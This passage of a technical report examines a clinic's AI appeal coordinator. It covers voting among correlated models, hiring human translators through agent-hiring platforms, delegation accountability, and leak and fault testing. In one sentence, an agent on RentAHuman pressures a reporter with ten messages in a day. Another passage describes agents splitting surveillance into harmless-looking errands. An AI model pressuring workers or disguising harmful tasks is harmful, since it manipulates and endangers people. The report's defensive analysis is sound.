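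The clinic could avoid further disclosure by asking one provider's model the same question several times, but it would gain little, because a model that strongly prefers a wrong answer will mostly repeat it. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on fact-checking, mathematics, code review and common misconceptions. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers reduced the average loss by only 0.001. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples.

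Combining answers from one model given different examples or context may help a little. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers that used the same model in this way were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. In competition mathematics, however, *Model Capability Dominates* rejects the idea that assigning a different reasoning strategy to each attempt improves voting.

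Models from different families did better than repeated samples in the tests by Li and Hai, but their errors still had an average correlation of about 0.6. This is a latent correlation, measured on an assumed underlying scale of judgement, and is usually higher than the correlation between right and wrong answers themselves. In a simplified version of their model, even an infinitely large panel keeps an error rate of:

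Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are each right 90% of the time and have a latent correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 4.9%, roughly half a single model's error rate.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly the forecasting errors of different models correlate. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation.

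Spiro concludes that the three models act like one oracle with some noise, but the method, which correlates the models' errors, exaggerates their similarity. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If two good forecasters independently give a 70% chance to something that then doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7. Some of the correlation therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted. The correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives for human forecasters comes from earlier research, and all three models are now old.

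### A vote on Colombian law

The test closest to the clinic's policy question is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without web access. The majority answer was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

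Correlated errors only partly explain why the vote lost to Gemini. Every model also had an equal vote, although their accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The vote beat the models' average accuracy of 74.6% by about ten points. Voting would therefore have helped a user who had no idea which model to choose, but it would not have improved on a well-informed choice.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues infer that the group "knows" the answer but that no vote can recover it. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). On the hardest questions, the one model with the right answer may have been lucky.

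*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that question format affects how often every model fails on the same question. On 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed on 10 of them.

A method that chooses one of the models' answers can't be right on a question that every model gets wrong. Chen calls the share of such questions β, so the method's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330, or 5.2%, so no vote or router could have exceeded 94.8%. The best single model reached 83.6%. Chen also proves that, for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine β. The clinic would therefore have to measure β directly, by giving all three of its models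 invented appeals with known answers and counting those that all three get wrong.

### Shared weaknesses or hard questions?

The claim that language models agree too much is often called the monoculture thesis. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that "too much" depends on the baseline a researcher chooses. The study with the 60% figure, which Garg also co-wrote, used a baseline that assumed models choose at random among the wrong options. But some questions are harder than others and some wrong options are more tempting, so even two people who have never met may choose the same wrong answer.

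Jo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a baseline that allows for difficulty. They treated each answer option as a separate item *i*, and let the chance that model *j* judges it correctly be:

P(correct) = Φ(*a*_i × θ_j + *d*_i)

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, *d* describes how easy the item is, and *a* describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. On the Helm data, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

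This does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model in a group gets the same questions wrong because of a shared blind spot, the analysis treats those questions as difficult. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared once they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

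Despite the objection, Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture in the Hugging Face data, because the models formed two clusters that matched their origins, such as common contributors and model families, rather than their strengths in particular subjects. They consider the Helm data inconclusive, because its models may be too alike to reveal what they share.

The clinic's voting calculation also still holds, because a majority fails whenever most of the models are wrong, whatever the cause. Suppose each of the three models is right 99% of the time on easy policy questions and 81% on hard ones, half the questions are hard, and the models err independently within each group. Each model is still right 90% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 95.3% of the time instead of 97.2%, so differences in difficulty alone remove about a quarter of the benefit of voting.

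The clinic's remedy depends on the cause. If related models share a weakness, the clinic can replace one with a less similar model, but if the question is hard for every model, a better source or a person will help more. For instance, two of the ten hardest Colombian questions concerned a resolution that the models had not received, so no choice of models could have solved the problem.

### Majority, weights or the best model

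Giving each model an equal vote can be less accurate than using the best model alone, even when their errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time. When the two weaker models outvote the strong one on a yes-or-no question, the strong one is still right about 62% of the time.

Real groups of models show the same effect. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 commercial and open models. On average, the majority answer scored two points below the group's best member on an easy set of questions and ten points below on a hard set. In a separate comparison on the hard set, mixed groups of three models with similar accuracy beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 points on average.

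Voting also adds little when the best models share most of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best three-judge panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone, and needed three times as many model calls.

If the clinic knows each model's record, it can weight the votes. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *OrchSLM*, studied this with seven small models, each of which answered every question several times without seeing the others' replies. Each model's weight depends on its past accuracy:

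weight_i = accuracy_i^κ / Σ_j accuracy_j^κ

With κ = 0, all models have equal weight, and a very large κ gives all the weight to the best one. For models with records of 90%, 80% and 70%, κ = 10 gives weights of about 72%, 22% and 6%. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly with the best equal-weight setting and the best setting overall:

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Best setting | At least one model right |
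|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.4 | 79.4 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.5 | 91.7 | 97.6 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 39.1 | 43.3 | 78.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 63.0 | 64.0 | 84.2 |

The search included equal weights, so the best overall setting can't score below the best equal-weight setting. Gains of about one point are therefore weak evidence that unequal weights help, but the gains on MATH-500 and GPQA are more convincing. On MATH-500, one model was much better than the rest, and using that model alone was nearly as good as any other method.

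Zhang and Yao also compared two signs of confidence. Self-consistency means that a model repeats its own answer, and mutual agreement means that other models support it. When all models had equal weight, neither sign was clearly more useful. When the better models had more weight, self-consistency was slightly more useful in arithmetic and mutual agreement in the broad academic test, but both differences were under one point. A model's consistent answer can still be wrong, so the clinic should give weight to either sign only if the model has a good record on similar questions.

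Accuracy usually peaked with three or four models. Adding more increased the chance that at least one was right, but also added support for wrong answers. Some models often voted for the chosen answer without making the system more accurate, and removing them sometimes improved accuracy. All seven models have at most about nine billion parameters, so a clinic could run such a vote on its own computer without disclosing any data.

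Several models from one family can also distort the vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that when the members of a large family make nearly the same errors, their votes are counted separately but amount to about one independent vote. Its remedy is to hold a vote within each family and count the result as one vote. This works only if every family is right more often than wrong.

The clinic also doesn't have to require a majority. Suppose the models decide whether the policy contains a valid ground for appeal. Missing one could leave the patient without the treatment, while pursuing a false one takes a few minutes of staff time. The coordinator could therefore pass a ground to staff if even one model reports it. With *c* = 0.6, this would lower the share of valid grounds missed from 7.1% to 6.0%, but raise the share of invalid ones that staff read from 7.1% to 16.8%. If the models' errors were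 independent, only 0.1% of valid grounds would be missed.

Li and Hai found that setting the threshold according to how serious each mistake would be reduced losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four-fifths of the improvement came from considering this seriousness and each model's error rates, and the rest came from measuring how the models' errors were correlated. The first is much easier for a small clinic to do.

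### Which votes to check

Staff can't check every answer, so it seems sensible to check only the close votes. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when this works. The calculation uses nine artificial voters, not real models. Each normally errs 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases all nine rely on the same misleading evidence and err much more often. A verifier, which is wrong 2% of the time, replaces the majority's answer in the cases it checks. The close votes are those that split 5–4 or 6–3:

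| | Voters err 80% of the time on misleading evidence | Voters err 90% of the time on misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Share of cases checked | 26.15% | 24.06% |
| Error after checking close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Error after checking at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Error after checking where the expected gain is highest | 7.93% | 6.73% |

When misleading evidence makes each voter wrong 80% of the time, close votes are the best ones to check. At 90%, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, because the misleading evidence often convinces all nine voters. Of 1,000 cases, about 39 are then unanimously wrong and about 121 unanimously right. Because roughly a quarter of the unanimous answers are wrong, the best rule is to check unanimous answers first.

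The verifier also has to use different evidence from the voters. If it is always wrong when the voters share a misleading source, checking every case in the 80% example produces an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than no checks. A fourth outside model would fail in this way if it read the same outdated policy. A verification gate could avoid this by using a program that looks up the quoted rule in the current policy.

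The clinic's three-model mixture lies between these two examples. With *c* = 0.6, the majority is wrong on 7.1% of questions. All three models are wrong on 6.0%, and they split on the other 1.1%. Even if staff resolved every split perfectly, the error rate would fall only to 6.0%. Checking a split would still find an error somewhat more often than checking a unanimous answer, about once in 10 cases compared with once in 15.

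For the policy question, the clinic should therefore start with the provider whose model has done best on its invented appeals, and check the quoted rule against the current policy. If that model has no clear lead and the question contains nothing about a patient, the coordinator can ask all three. Staff should read the answers whenever the models disagree, along with a random sample of the unanimous answers. The sample would let the clinic estimate how often all three models agree on a wrong answer, which it can't learn from the votes alone.

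## Delegating to human workers

When the models disagree about a policy rule, the clinic's staff can read the rule themselves, but they can't read the foreign hospital's letter, so someone outside the clinic has to check the coordinator's rough translation. Like a request to a cloud model provider, this shows a patient's data to another outsider, but the clinic has different ways to choose, restrain and pay a person.

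### Why the system still needs people

Human workers can do physical tasks for the coordinator, such as collecting a paper record from a hospital archive. They can also take legal responsibility, as when a doctor signs a statement that a treatment is necessary or a sworn translator certifies a document. Other tasks need expert judgement, for example on whether a patient's liver damage rules out a cheaper drug.

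People can also catch mistakes that the models share. Several models may misread the same idiom because they learned from similar text, while a translator who has worked in that country's hospitals would probably recognise it. The clinic loses this benefit if the translator simply asks one of those models.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that designers should decide where human judgement is most useful rather than only minimise the number of human actions. In the hospital letter, for example, the translator's time is better spent on the paragraph about methotrexate than on the letterhead.

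### Services through which software hires people

The best-known service is RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026. AI agents can connect to it through an API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some of the first tasks, such as collecting a registered package from a post office and holding up a sign in public for $100.

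RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* describes how a customer hires a worker through the service. The customer states the task, the place and the proof required, then chooses a worker or lets an agent choose. The worker sends the proof. Once the customer approves it, the service releases the payment from escrow, where a third party holds it until the work is done.

The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but some may be inactive, and demand has been much smaller. Soon after launch, it claimed 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*.

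For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Customers had posted 99 of them (32.7%) through the API or MCP. One account, apparently connected to a coding assistant, posted seven software and design jobs. Another offered to pay for a delivery in Barcelona at an exact time. People can also use the API and MCP themselves, so the 32.7% figure doesn't show how often software chose the task. Customers had filled fewer than 3% of the listings' 12,049 places for workers.

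*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Labels described the customer as human in 676 listings and linked the customer to an agent or bot in only 72, which were posted under 20 names. Nobody had verified these labels. Customers had already cancelled 404 of the listings. Of two rival markets, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none.

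These services are therefore real, but they are weak evidence that software regularly hires people without a person directing it. They are also a poor place to find someone to read a medical letter. The clinic would do better to have the coordinator prepare the job and a staff member hire a translator through an agency or a professional register.

### Who answers for the work

The delegation framework by Tomašev and colleagues covers authority, responsibility and accountability. For the hospital letter, the clinic could divide them like this:

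- **Authority:** The coordinator may write the instructions and suggest a translator. Only a staff member may hire the translator and release the letter.
- **Responsibility:** The translator is responsible for an accurate translation, and the staff member for giving the translator the right document and clear instructions.
- **Accountability:** The clinic answers to the patient for the result.

Liability in the framework follows the contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, A can claim against B for C's mistake, and B can then claim against C. This doesn't work when B is software. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the worker's contract must be with someone else, possibly the agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the marketplace. The clinic can remove this doubt by signing the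 translator's contract in its own name.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains. These are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. The clinic's coordinator can't pay damages, so it can only stop and ask. It should do so before the clinic hires anyone, and again if the translator wants to pass the letter to a colleague.

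Adding a person does not make a system accountable if that person has no real control. The framework warns against the "moral crumple zone", in which someone is blamed for a machine's decision that they could not change. The clinic would create one if it gave a doctor two minutes to read and sign a ten-page appeal.

The framework is a proposal, and its paper reports no experiments. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) turns parts of it into working software that controls how agents spend money. The software checks each payment against eight rules, including a spending limit, a list of approved recipients and a review of the first payment to anyone new. If a payment breaks a rule, the owner has to approve it.

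Wang's targets were for the software to automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments, block or refer no more than 5% of legitimate ones, and add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical payment. The code comes with 208 tests. A clinic could use such rules to stop its coordinator from overspending, but the rules provide no evidence about whether people do good work, or are treated fairly, when an AI system delegates to them.

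### Writing the subtask

Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can check the result, and otherwise dividing it further. This is difficult with a translation, because nobody at the clinic can read the original. The coordinator can make part of it checkable by asking for a separate list of drugs, doses and dates, which a program can compare with the original letter. The instructions might read:

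> Compare the draft translation with the original letter. Correct every error of meaning and mark your corrections. List all drugs, doses and dates in the original. Mark anything you can't read or are unsure about. Please don't put any part of the letter into an online translator or chatbot. The fee is $60, payable within seven days of delivery even if we no longer need the translation. The clinic's office manager will answer questions.

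Instructions to a worker should name a person to contact, because workers may hesitate to question what they are told. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a difference in rank or experience large enough to discourage people from speaking up. For example, a translator who suspects a page is missing should be able to ask someone who can open the file.

### Choosing the worker

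The clinic needs to know who the translator is, because it can't enforce a confidentiality agreement against an anonymous account. A staff member can check the person's name in a professional register and ask for references. The translator's documents are private too, so the coordinator shouldn't send them to an outside model for checking.

To assess skill, the clinic can set a test with known answers. Suppose that it has 20 questions on medical phrases and a pass mark of 19. If a worker answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and the answers are independent, then:

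P(pass) = 20 × *p*¹⁹ × (1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰

A worker who is right 80% of the time passes with probability 6.9%, and one who is right 95% of the time passes with probability 73.6%. The test keeps out most of the weaker workers, but it also rejects more than a quarter of the good ones. A lower pass mark or a longer test changes the balance:

| Test | Worker who is right 80% of the time passes | Worker who is right 95% of the time passes |
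|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, pass mark 19 | 6.9% | 73.6% |
| 20 questions, pass mark 18 | 20.6% | 92.5% |
| 40 questions, pass mark 36 | 7.6% | 95.2% |

The longer test is nearly as good at keeping out weak workers and rejects only about one good worker in 20. But it takes twice as long, so the clinic should pay applicants for their time. If the clinic can afford only 20 questions, it could invite people who score 18 to answer a few more instead of rejecting them.

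A worker who passes the test may still be weak, especially if few good workers apply. If one applicant in ten is right 95% of the time and the rest are right 80% of the time, only 54% of those who pass the original test are good workers. Retakes make the test less reliable. With new questions each time, a weak worker who tries five times has a 30% chance of passing at least once, so the clinic should limit attempts per person, not per account.

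### Limiting what the worker sees

The principle of least privilege applies to people as well as programs, so the translator should receive only the letter and the draft. The coordinator can replace the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number in both documents with reversible placeholders. It can't hide the diagnosis or the drugs, because the translator has to check them.

Splitting the letter between two translators would show each of them less of the text, but the meaning of a phrase on page two may depend on page one. For a short letter, one trustworthy translator is probably safer than two who each have to guess at the context.

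The clinic could show the letter through a viewer that blocks copying and closes when the job is finished. This prevents careless copying, but someone can still photograph the screen. The clinic can't undo the disclosure, so approval is most useful before the translator opens the letter.

### How trust in a person differs from trust in a model

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, which is a public record of past work, from trust, which is one customer's judgement about a particular task. A translator with an excellent record on hotel brochures may still be the wrong person for a medical letter. Workers can also build a good record by accepting only easy jobs, so the clinic should look for references from similar work.

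| | Outside model | Human worker |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The provider can store the exact text, and can also delete it | The worker may remember the unusual parts, and nobody can delete them |
| Confidentiality | The provider's contract and data protection law | A contract and, in some professions, a legal duty of secrecy |
| Performance | The clinic can run hundreds of cheap tests, but an update may change the model | The clinic can run few tests, and the worker may be tired or distracted |
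| Damages | The provider has money but may limit its liability | The worker may have neither money nor insurance |

A confidentiality agreement should cover what the translator remembers as well as the files, and should continue after the job ends. A freelance translator may also have the legal duties of a data processor. Translators can still gossip despite these duties, but one with a professional licence and regular clients has more to lose by it than a stranger hired through a marketplace.

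A human translator may also recognise the patient. This is more likely when the letter's language is spoken by a small community, because the translator could identify a neighbour from an unusual illness and a hospital's name. The clinic could reduce this risk by choosing a translator from another city, but that would not reduce the risk from a provider.

### The second leak

A translator who pastes the letter into a chatbot sends it to a provider that the clinic never approved, perhaps through a free account with weaker terms. The coordinator's filters can't prevent this, because the text leaves from the translator's computer. The chatbot might also make the same mistake as the clinic's own model, which would defeat the purpose of hiring a person.

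For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke data and a classifier that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

A follow-up by the same group, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that around 30% of workers used language models when they received no instructions about them. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced the rate by about half. But when workers were asked not to use language models, their summaries contained fewer of the important keywords. In a later survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of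 participants from an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions.

All three studies concern small online tasks, not confidential documents, so they are only a rough guide to what a professional translator would do. A signed agreement might lower the rate, but translators also routinely use translation software. If each of three translators, working on separate letters, independently had a 30% chance of using an outside model, the chance that at least one letter leaked would be about 66%. If precautions halved each translator's chance to 15%, the chance of a leak would still be about 39%.

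A ban alone is therefore not enough. The clinic can also give the translator a permitted alternative, such as a local translation model and a medical dictionary on a computer that can't reach public chatbots. This would remove much of the temptation to use an outside service. For a very sensitive letter, the translator could work at the clinic.

The same problem affects the qualification test. If applicants take it at home, the score may reflect their chatbot's ability, so the clinic should supervise at least part of the test.

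### Checking, paying and settling disputes

The proof a customer asks for can compromise the worker's privacy. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37.1% of listings asked for photographs, 30.9% for proof of identity and 24.4% for the use or verification of an outside account. Some of these requirements may have been part of the task. The clinic needs proof of identity when it hires the translator, but afterwards it needs only the corrected translation and the list of drugs and dates. It has no reason to record the translator's screen or location.

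Payment after approval protects the customer better than the worker. For the February study, one researcher applied for a task that required following an Instagram page, did so and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar consider this consistent with customers collecting free work, though customers may also have closed some listings without receiving any work.

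Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that protect both sides, with compensation for cancelled work and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. Payment would be automatic unless the customer objected within a set period and put down a deposit. If software could not settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide. The worker would also have to put down a deposit before starting, which could exclude people who need the money most.

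Existing services settle disputes differently. On KlawWorker, a small service, workers can ask the company's staff to review work that an agent rejected, and the staff's decision is final. AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service* leave disputes and payments to code on a blockchain, and the operator states that it can't reverse the outcome. Code that can confirm a file arrived on time still can't judge whether a translator chose the right word for a symptom.

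The clinic should therefore not let its coordinator reject work or withhold payment. If a staff member has a specific objection, the translator should have a chance to respond, and a second translator can settle the dispute by reading only the disputed sentence. The coordinator can pay an undisputed invoice automatically if a spending rule caps the amount and a person approves the first payment to each new translator.

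### The worker's side

In the February listings, the median price was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of listings offered less than $10. Workers were asking for more, with hourly rates of about $25 to $70 on their profiles at the launch, according to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*. Advertised prices also leave out unpaid time. Suppose a $25 task takes half an hour, each application takes five minutes, one application in ten succeeds, and proving the work was done takes another ten minutes. The worker then earns about $17 an hour instead of $50.

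Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered his time to AI agents for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. One person's experience may not be typical, but software can easily send repeated messages, so the clinic should limit how often its coordinator may contact a worker.

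RentAHuman's founder describes the business on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page as "turning humans into API's endpoints". By contrast, Tomašev and colleagues want AI delegators to respect the dignity of human work and avoid micromanagement. They cite research that links automated management in ride-hailing and logistics to stress, health risks and worse jobs. They also suggest occasionally giving people tasks that software could do, so they keep their skills. The clinic's staff could write some appeals themselves, which would help them judge the coordinator's drafts.

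Close direction may also have legal consequences. The JURIST commentary argues that the more exactly software specifies a job, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. On a similar question, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, but an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. Mixon (2026), in *AI is hiring*, asks who the employer is when an agent sends someone to photograph warehouse equipment and that person breaks an ankle. The clinic should settle this question with its insurer before sending anyone to collect a record.

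Workers may not know that they are working for software. In February, RentAHuman's data labelled the customer as human in 300 of 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the API or MCP. Workers may also not know what a task is for. The JURIST commentary describes how an agent could divide the surveillance of one person into several errands, each of which looks harmless to the worker doing it. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of abuse, such as fraud and impersonation, in 35 listings by one of their counts and 51 by another. Their seven simple filters caught 51 such listings with one false alarm, but they wrote them after labelling the same listings, so the filters would probably do worse on new ones.

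A worker's need to know the purpose of a job conflicts with the patient's privacy, but the worker can decide whether the job is acceptable without knowing every detail. The clinic can tell the translator that a medical practice needs the letter for an insurance matter, that software wrote the instructions, and which member of staff is responsible for them. It can leave out the patient's name, the insurer and the reasons for the dispute.

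## Testing the whole system and tracing its failures

The rewriter, the translator and the checks can each pass their own tests and still produce a bad appeal. For example, the rewriter might delete the mention of liver damage from a request. The outside model would then write a fluent letter without it, and the checking program would accept the letter because every fact in it appears in the file. Only someone who knows what the letter should have contained would notice that its best argument is missing. The clinic therefore has to test complete appeals, using invented patients and known correct answers.

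### Comparing the system with simpler ones

The clinic can run the same invented appeals three ways: on its own computer alone, with one outside model that receives the whole file, and with the full system. The local run shows whether outside help is worth having. The unprotected run shows how much the privacy measures reduce quality. A staff member can grade each letter against a list of required facts without knowing which system wrote it.

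Han, Saikumar and colleagues (2026), in *AgBench*, made a similar comparison with 60 tasks, including file analysis, office work and programming. Qwen3.8-27B ran on the user's machine, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was the cloud model. They also tested two hybrids. In one, the cloud model led and gave work to the local model. In the other, the local model led and asked the cloud model for advice. These are the results on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, running one task at a time:

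| Arrangement | Tasks completed (of 60) | Average time on the same 29 tasks | Sensitive items sent to the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 35 | 7.0 minutes | 0% |
| Cloud model only | 50 | 2.1 minutes | 76% |
| Hybrid, cloud model leads | 39 | 15.8 minutes | 71% |
| Hybrid, local model leads | 44 | 6.8 minutes | 22% |

The last column shows the share of 527 sensitive items in the task files that reached the cloud model at least once, whether or not the task needed them. The number of successful tasks varied by up to six when the researchers repeated the runs, so the difference between 35 and 39 could be chance, but the gain from 35 to 44 is more convincing.

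The hybrid led by the local model cost more in API fees than using the cloud model for everything, even though it sent less than half as much text. Providers charge less for text that they have recently processed and stored, and a larger share of the hybrid's text was new. The hybrid also made the cloud model write 30% more.

When the workstation ran eight tasks at once, the same hybrid sent none of the sensitive items to the cloud. But it completed fewer than 12 of the 60 tasks, because the local model ran out of working memory on 43 of them. Some tasks probably failed before they could disclose anything. Judged by leak rate alone, this would have been the hybrid's best result. The clinic should report quality, cost and disclosure from the same runs, and count disclosures separately for the appeals that succeeded. *PAAC* also measures success and leaks together, over three independent trials.

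Testing every system on the same appeals makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the full system gets 80 of 100 appeals right and the local model gets 70. If exactly one of them is right on 20 appeals, the full system must be right on 15 of those and the local model on five. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time if the two were equally good. If exactly one is right on 40 appeals, the split is 25 to 15, and the probability is about 15%.

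The cost should include failed attempts and staff time. If 100 appeals cost $600 in total and 80 are correct, each correct appeal costs $7.50. The clinic should also run each appeal several times, because a system that averages 80% correct may fail on the same fifth of appeals every time or unpredictably on any of them. If it fails on the same ones, staff can learn to take those over.

### Planting invented identifiers

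To test for leaks, the clinic puts invented private details into the files and looks for them in everything that leaves the computer. Checking only the finished letter would miss many leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 invented scenarios from health care, finance, law and business, with one agent coordinating the work and passing parts of it to another. The final answer disclosed something it shouldn't have in 27.2% of runs, while the messages between the agents did so in 68.8%.

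In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer contained no leak but another channel did. The paper calls this the share of violations that a check of the final answer would miss, but that share is about 61%, counting only runs with a leak. The study used models from 2024, and it counts messages between agents as leaks even if both agents run inside one organisation. For the clinic, sending a message to an outside model is a disclosure, while sending it to its own local model is harmless.

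The best place to record messages is the point where they leave. In *PrivScope* (2026), a design for delegating from a device to the cloud, the cloud model sees only the single package of text that the local controller sends for each subtask. If the clinic's coordinator works this way, one program can save an exact copy of every package, including:

- the conversation history, attachments and file names;
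- the schema that sets the format of the reply;
- retries, including those sent to a different provider;
- error messages that the coordinator forwards for repair.

The test should deliberately cause some failures, for example by cutting the connection halfway through a request or crashing an outside model's program. The clinic then searches each provider's whole transcript for identifying details, because a first name in one message and a surname in another together identify the patient.

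El Yagoubi and colleagues planted three kinds of private data. Explicit markers are unique strings that a simple search can find. Format-valid fakes, such as an invented card number with a correct check digit, test whether a filter recognises the format. Natural-language facts, such as "his sister has epilepsy", test whether the system withholds information that it could easily rephrase.

Most leaks in the study were rephrased, so a search for exact markers found only 8% of them in 1,000 labelled passages. Adding patterns for number formats raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93%. The judge had seven billion parameters, small enough to run on an office computer. The combined method wrongly flagged about one in 20 clean passages, so a person has to read what it flags. The clinic should check its own detector by running it on a few transcripts that contain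 known leaks.

Blocking leaks can also lower task success. When El Yagoubi and colleagues masked unneeded private fields in messages and memory, leaks in those channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the additional failures were on tasks where the agents legitimately needed to share the data.

### What zero leaks in 300 tests means

Suppose that the clinic runs 300 independent tests and finds no leaks. If the true chance of a leak is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

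(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The clinic can then state with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without an event. With 30 clean tests the limit is about 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. At a rate just under 1%, a clinic that sends 500 appeals a year could still have several leaks.

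The upper limit on the leak rate depends on the share of leaks the detector finds. A search that finds only 8% of leaks would often find none even if leaks were common, so 300 clean results would rule out only leak rates above about 12%. With a detector that finds 93%, the limit stays close to 1%.

The tests also have to be independent of each other and resemble real work. Ten requests from one appeal count as one test, since a mistake in the first will probably recur in the others. Three hundred files made from one template have nearly the same problem. If every invented patient has a tidy typed record, the tests don't measure how the system handles scanned letters with a name in the footer.

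Even if all the planted details stay on the computer, a provider could still infer private information from the requests. A request might reveal a dispute with an insurer, or contain a birth year, district and condition that together match one person. To test for this, the clinic could give a strong model one provider's whole transcript and 100 invented patient files, and ask which patient the transcript concerns. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. A much higher score would prove that the requests identify patients, but a low score would show only that this model failed with these files. A real provider may know more, including which clinic sent the request.

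### Planting an error

A fault test puts a known error into one component and traces its effect on the result. Yu and colleagues did this with their paired runs, one clean and one with a planted error. To plant a factual error, a model made a single small, fluent change to the text, such as a different date or quantity. Two runs can differ by chance, so the clinic should also compare some pairs in which neither run has a planted error.

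The loss of accuracy depended mainly on how many agents received the error. When the error was in material that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, the loss was about two to four points. A system that did well without errors was not necessarily robust. When every agent received the error, and with the same 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a design where all the agents exchanged messages with each other, and from 34% to 28% in a design with rounds of feedback.

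The small loss from an error in one place gives the clinic little reassurance. The other agents in these tests still had the correct material, whereas the outside model that drafts the appeal never sees the patient's file. The tests also covered only Qwen models and questions that require combining facts from several documents.

The paired runs can also help to find the faulty component. A bad draft may be the drafting model's fault, or it may have inherited the problem from the extraction. Yu and colleagues subtract the inherited part:

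local loss = loss at this step − (*w* × loss at the step before)

Here *w* is how much of the earlier loss normally carries over, which they estimate from past runs. In an example with assumed numbers, if extraction lost 0.7, drafting lost 0.6 and *w* is 0.8, the drafting model's own share is only 0.04, so the clinic should repair the extraction.

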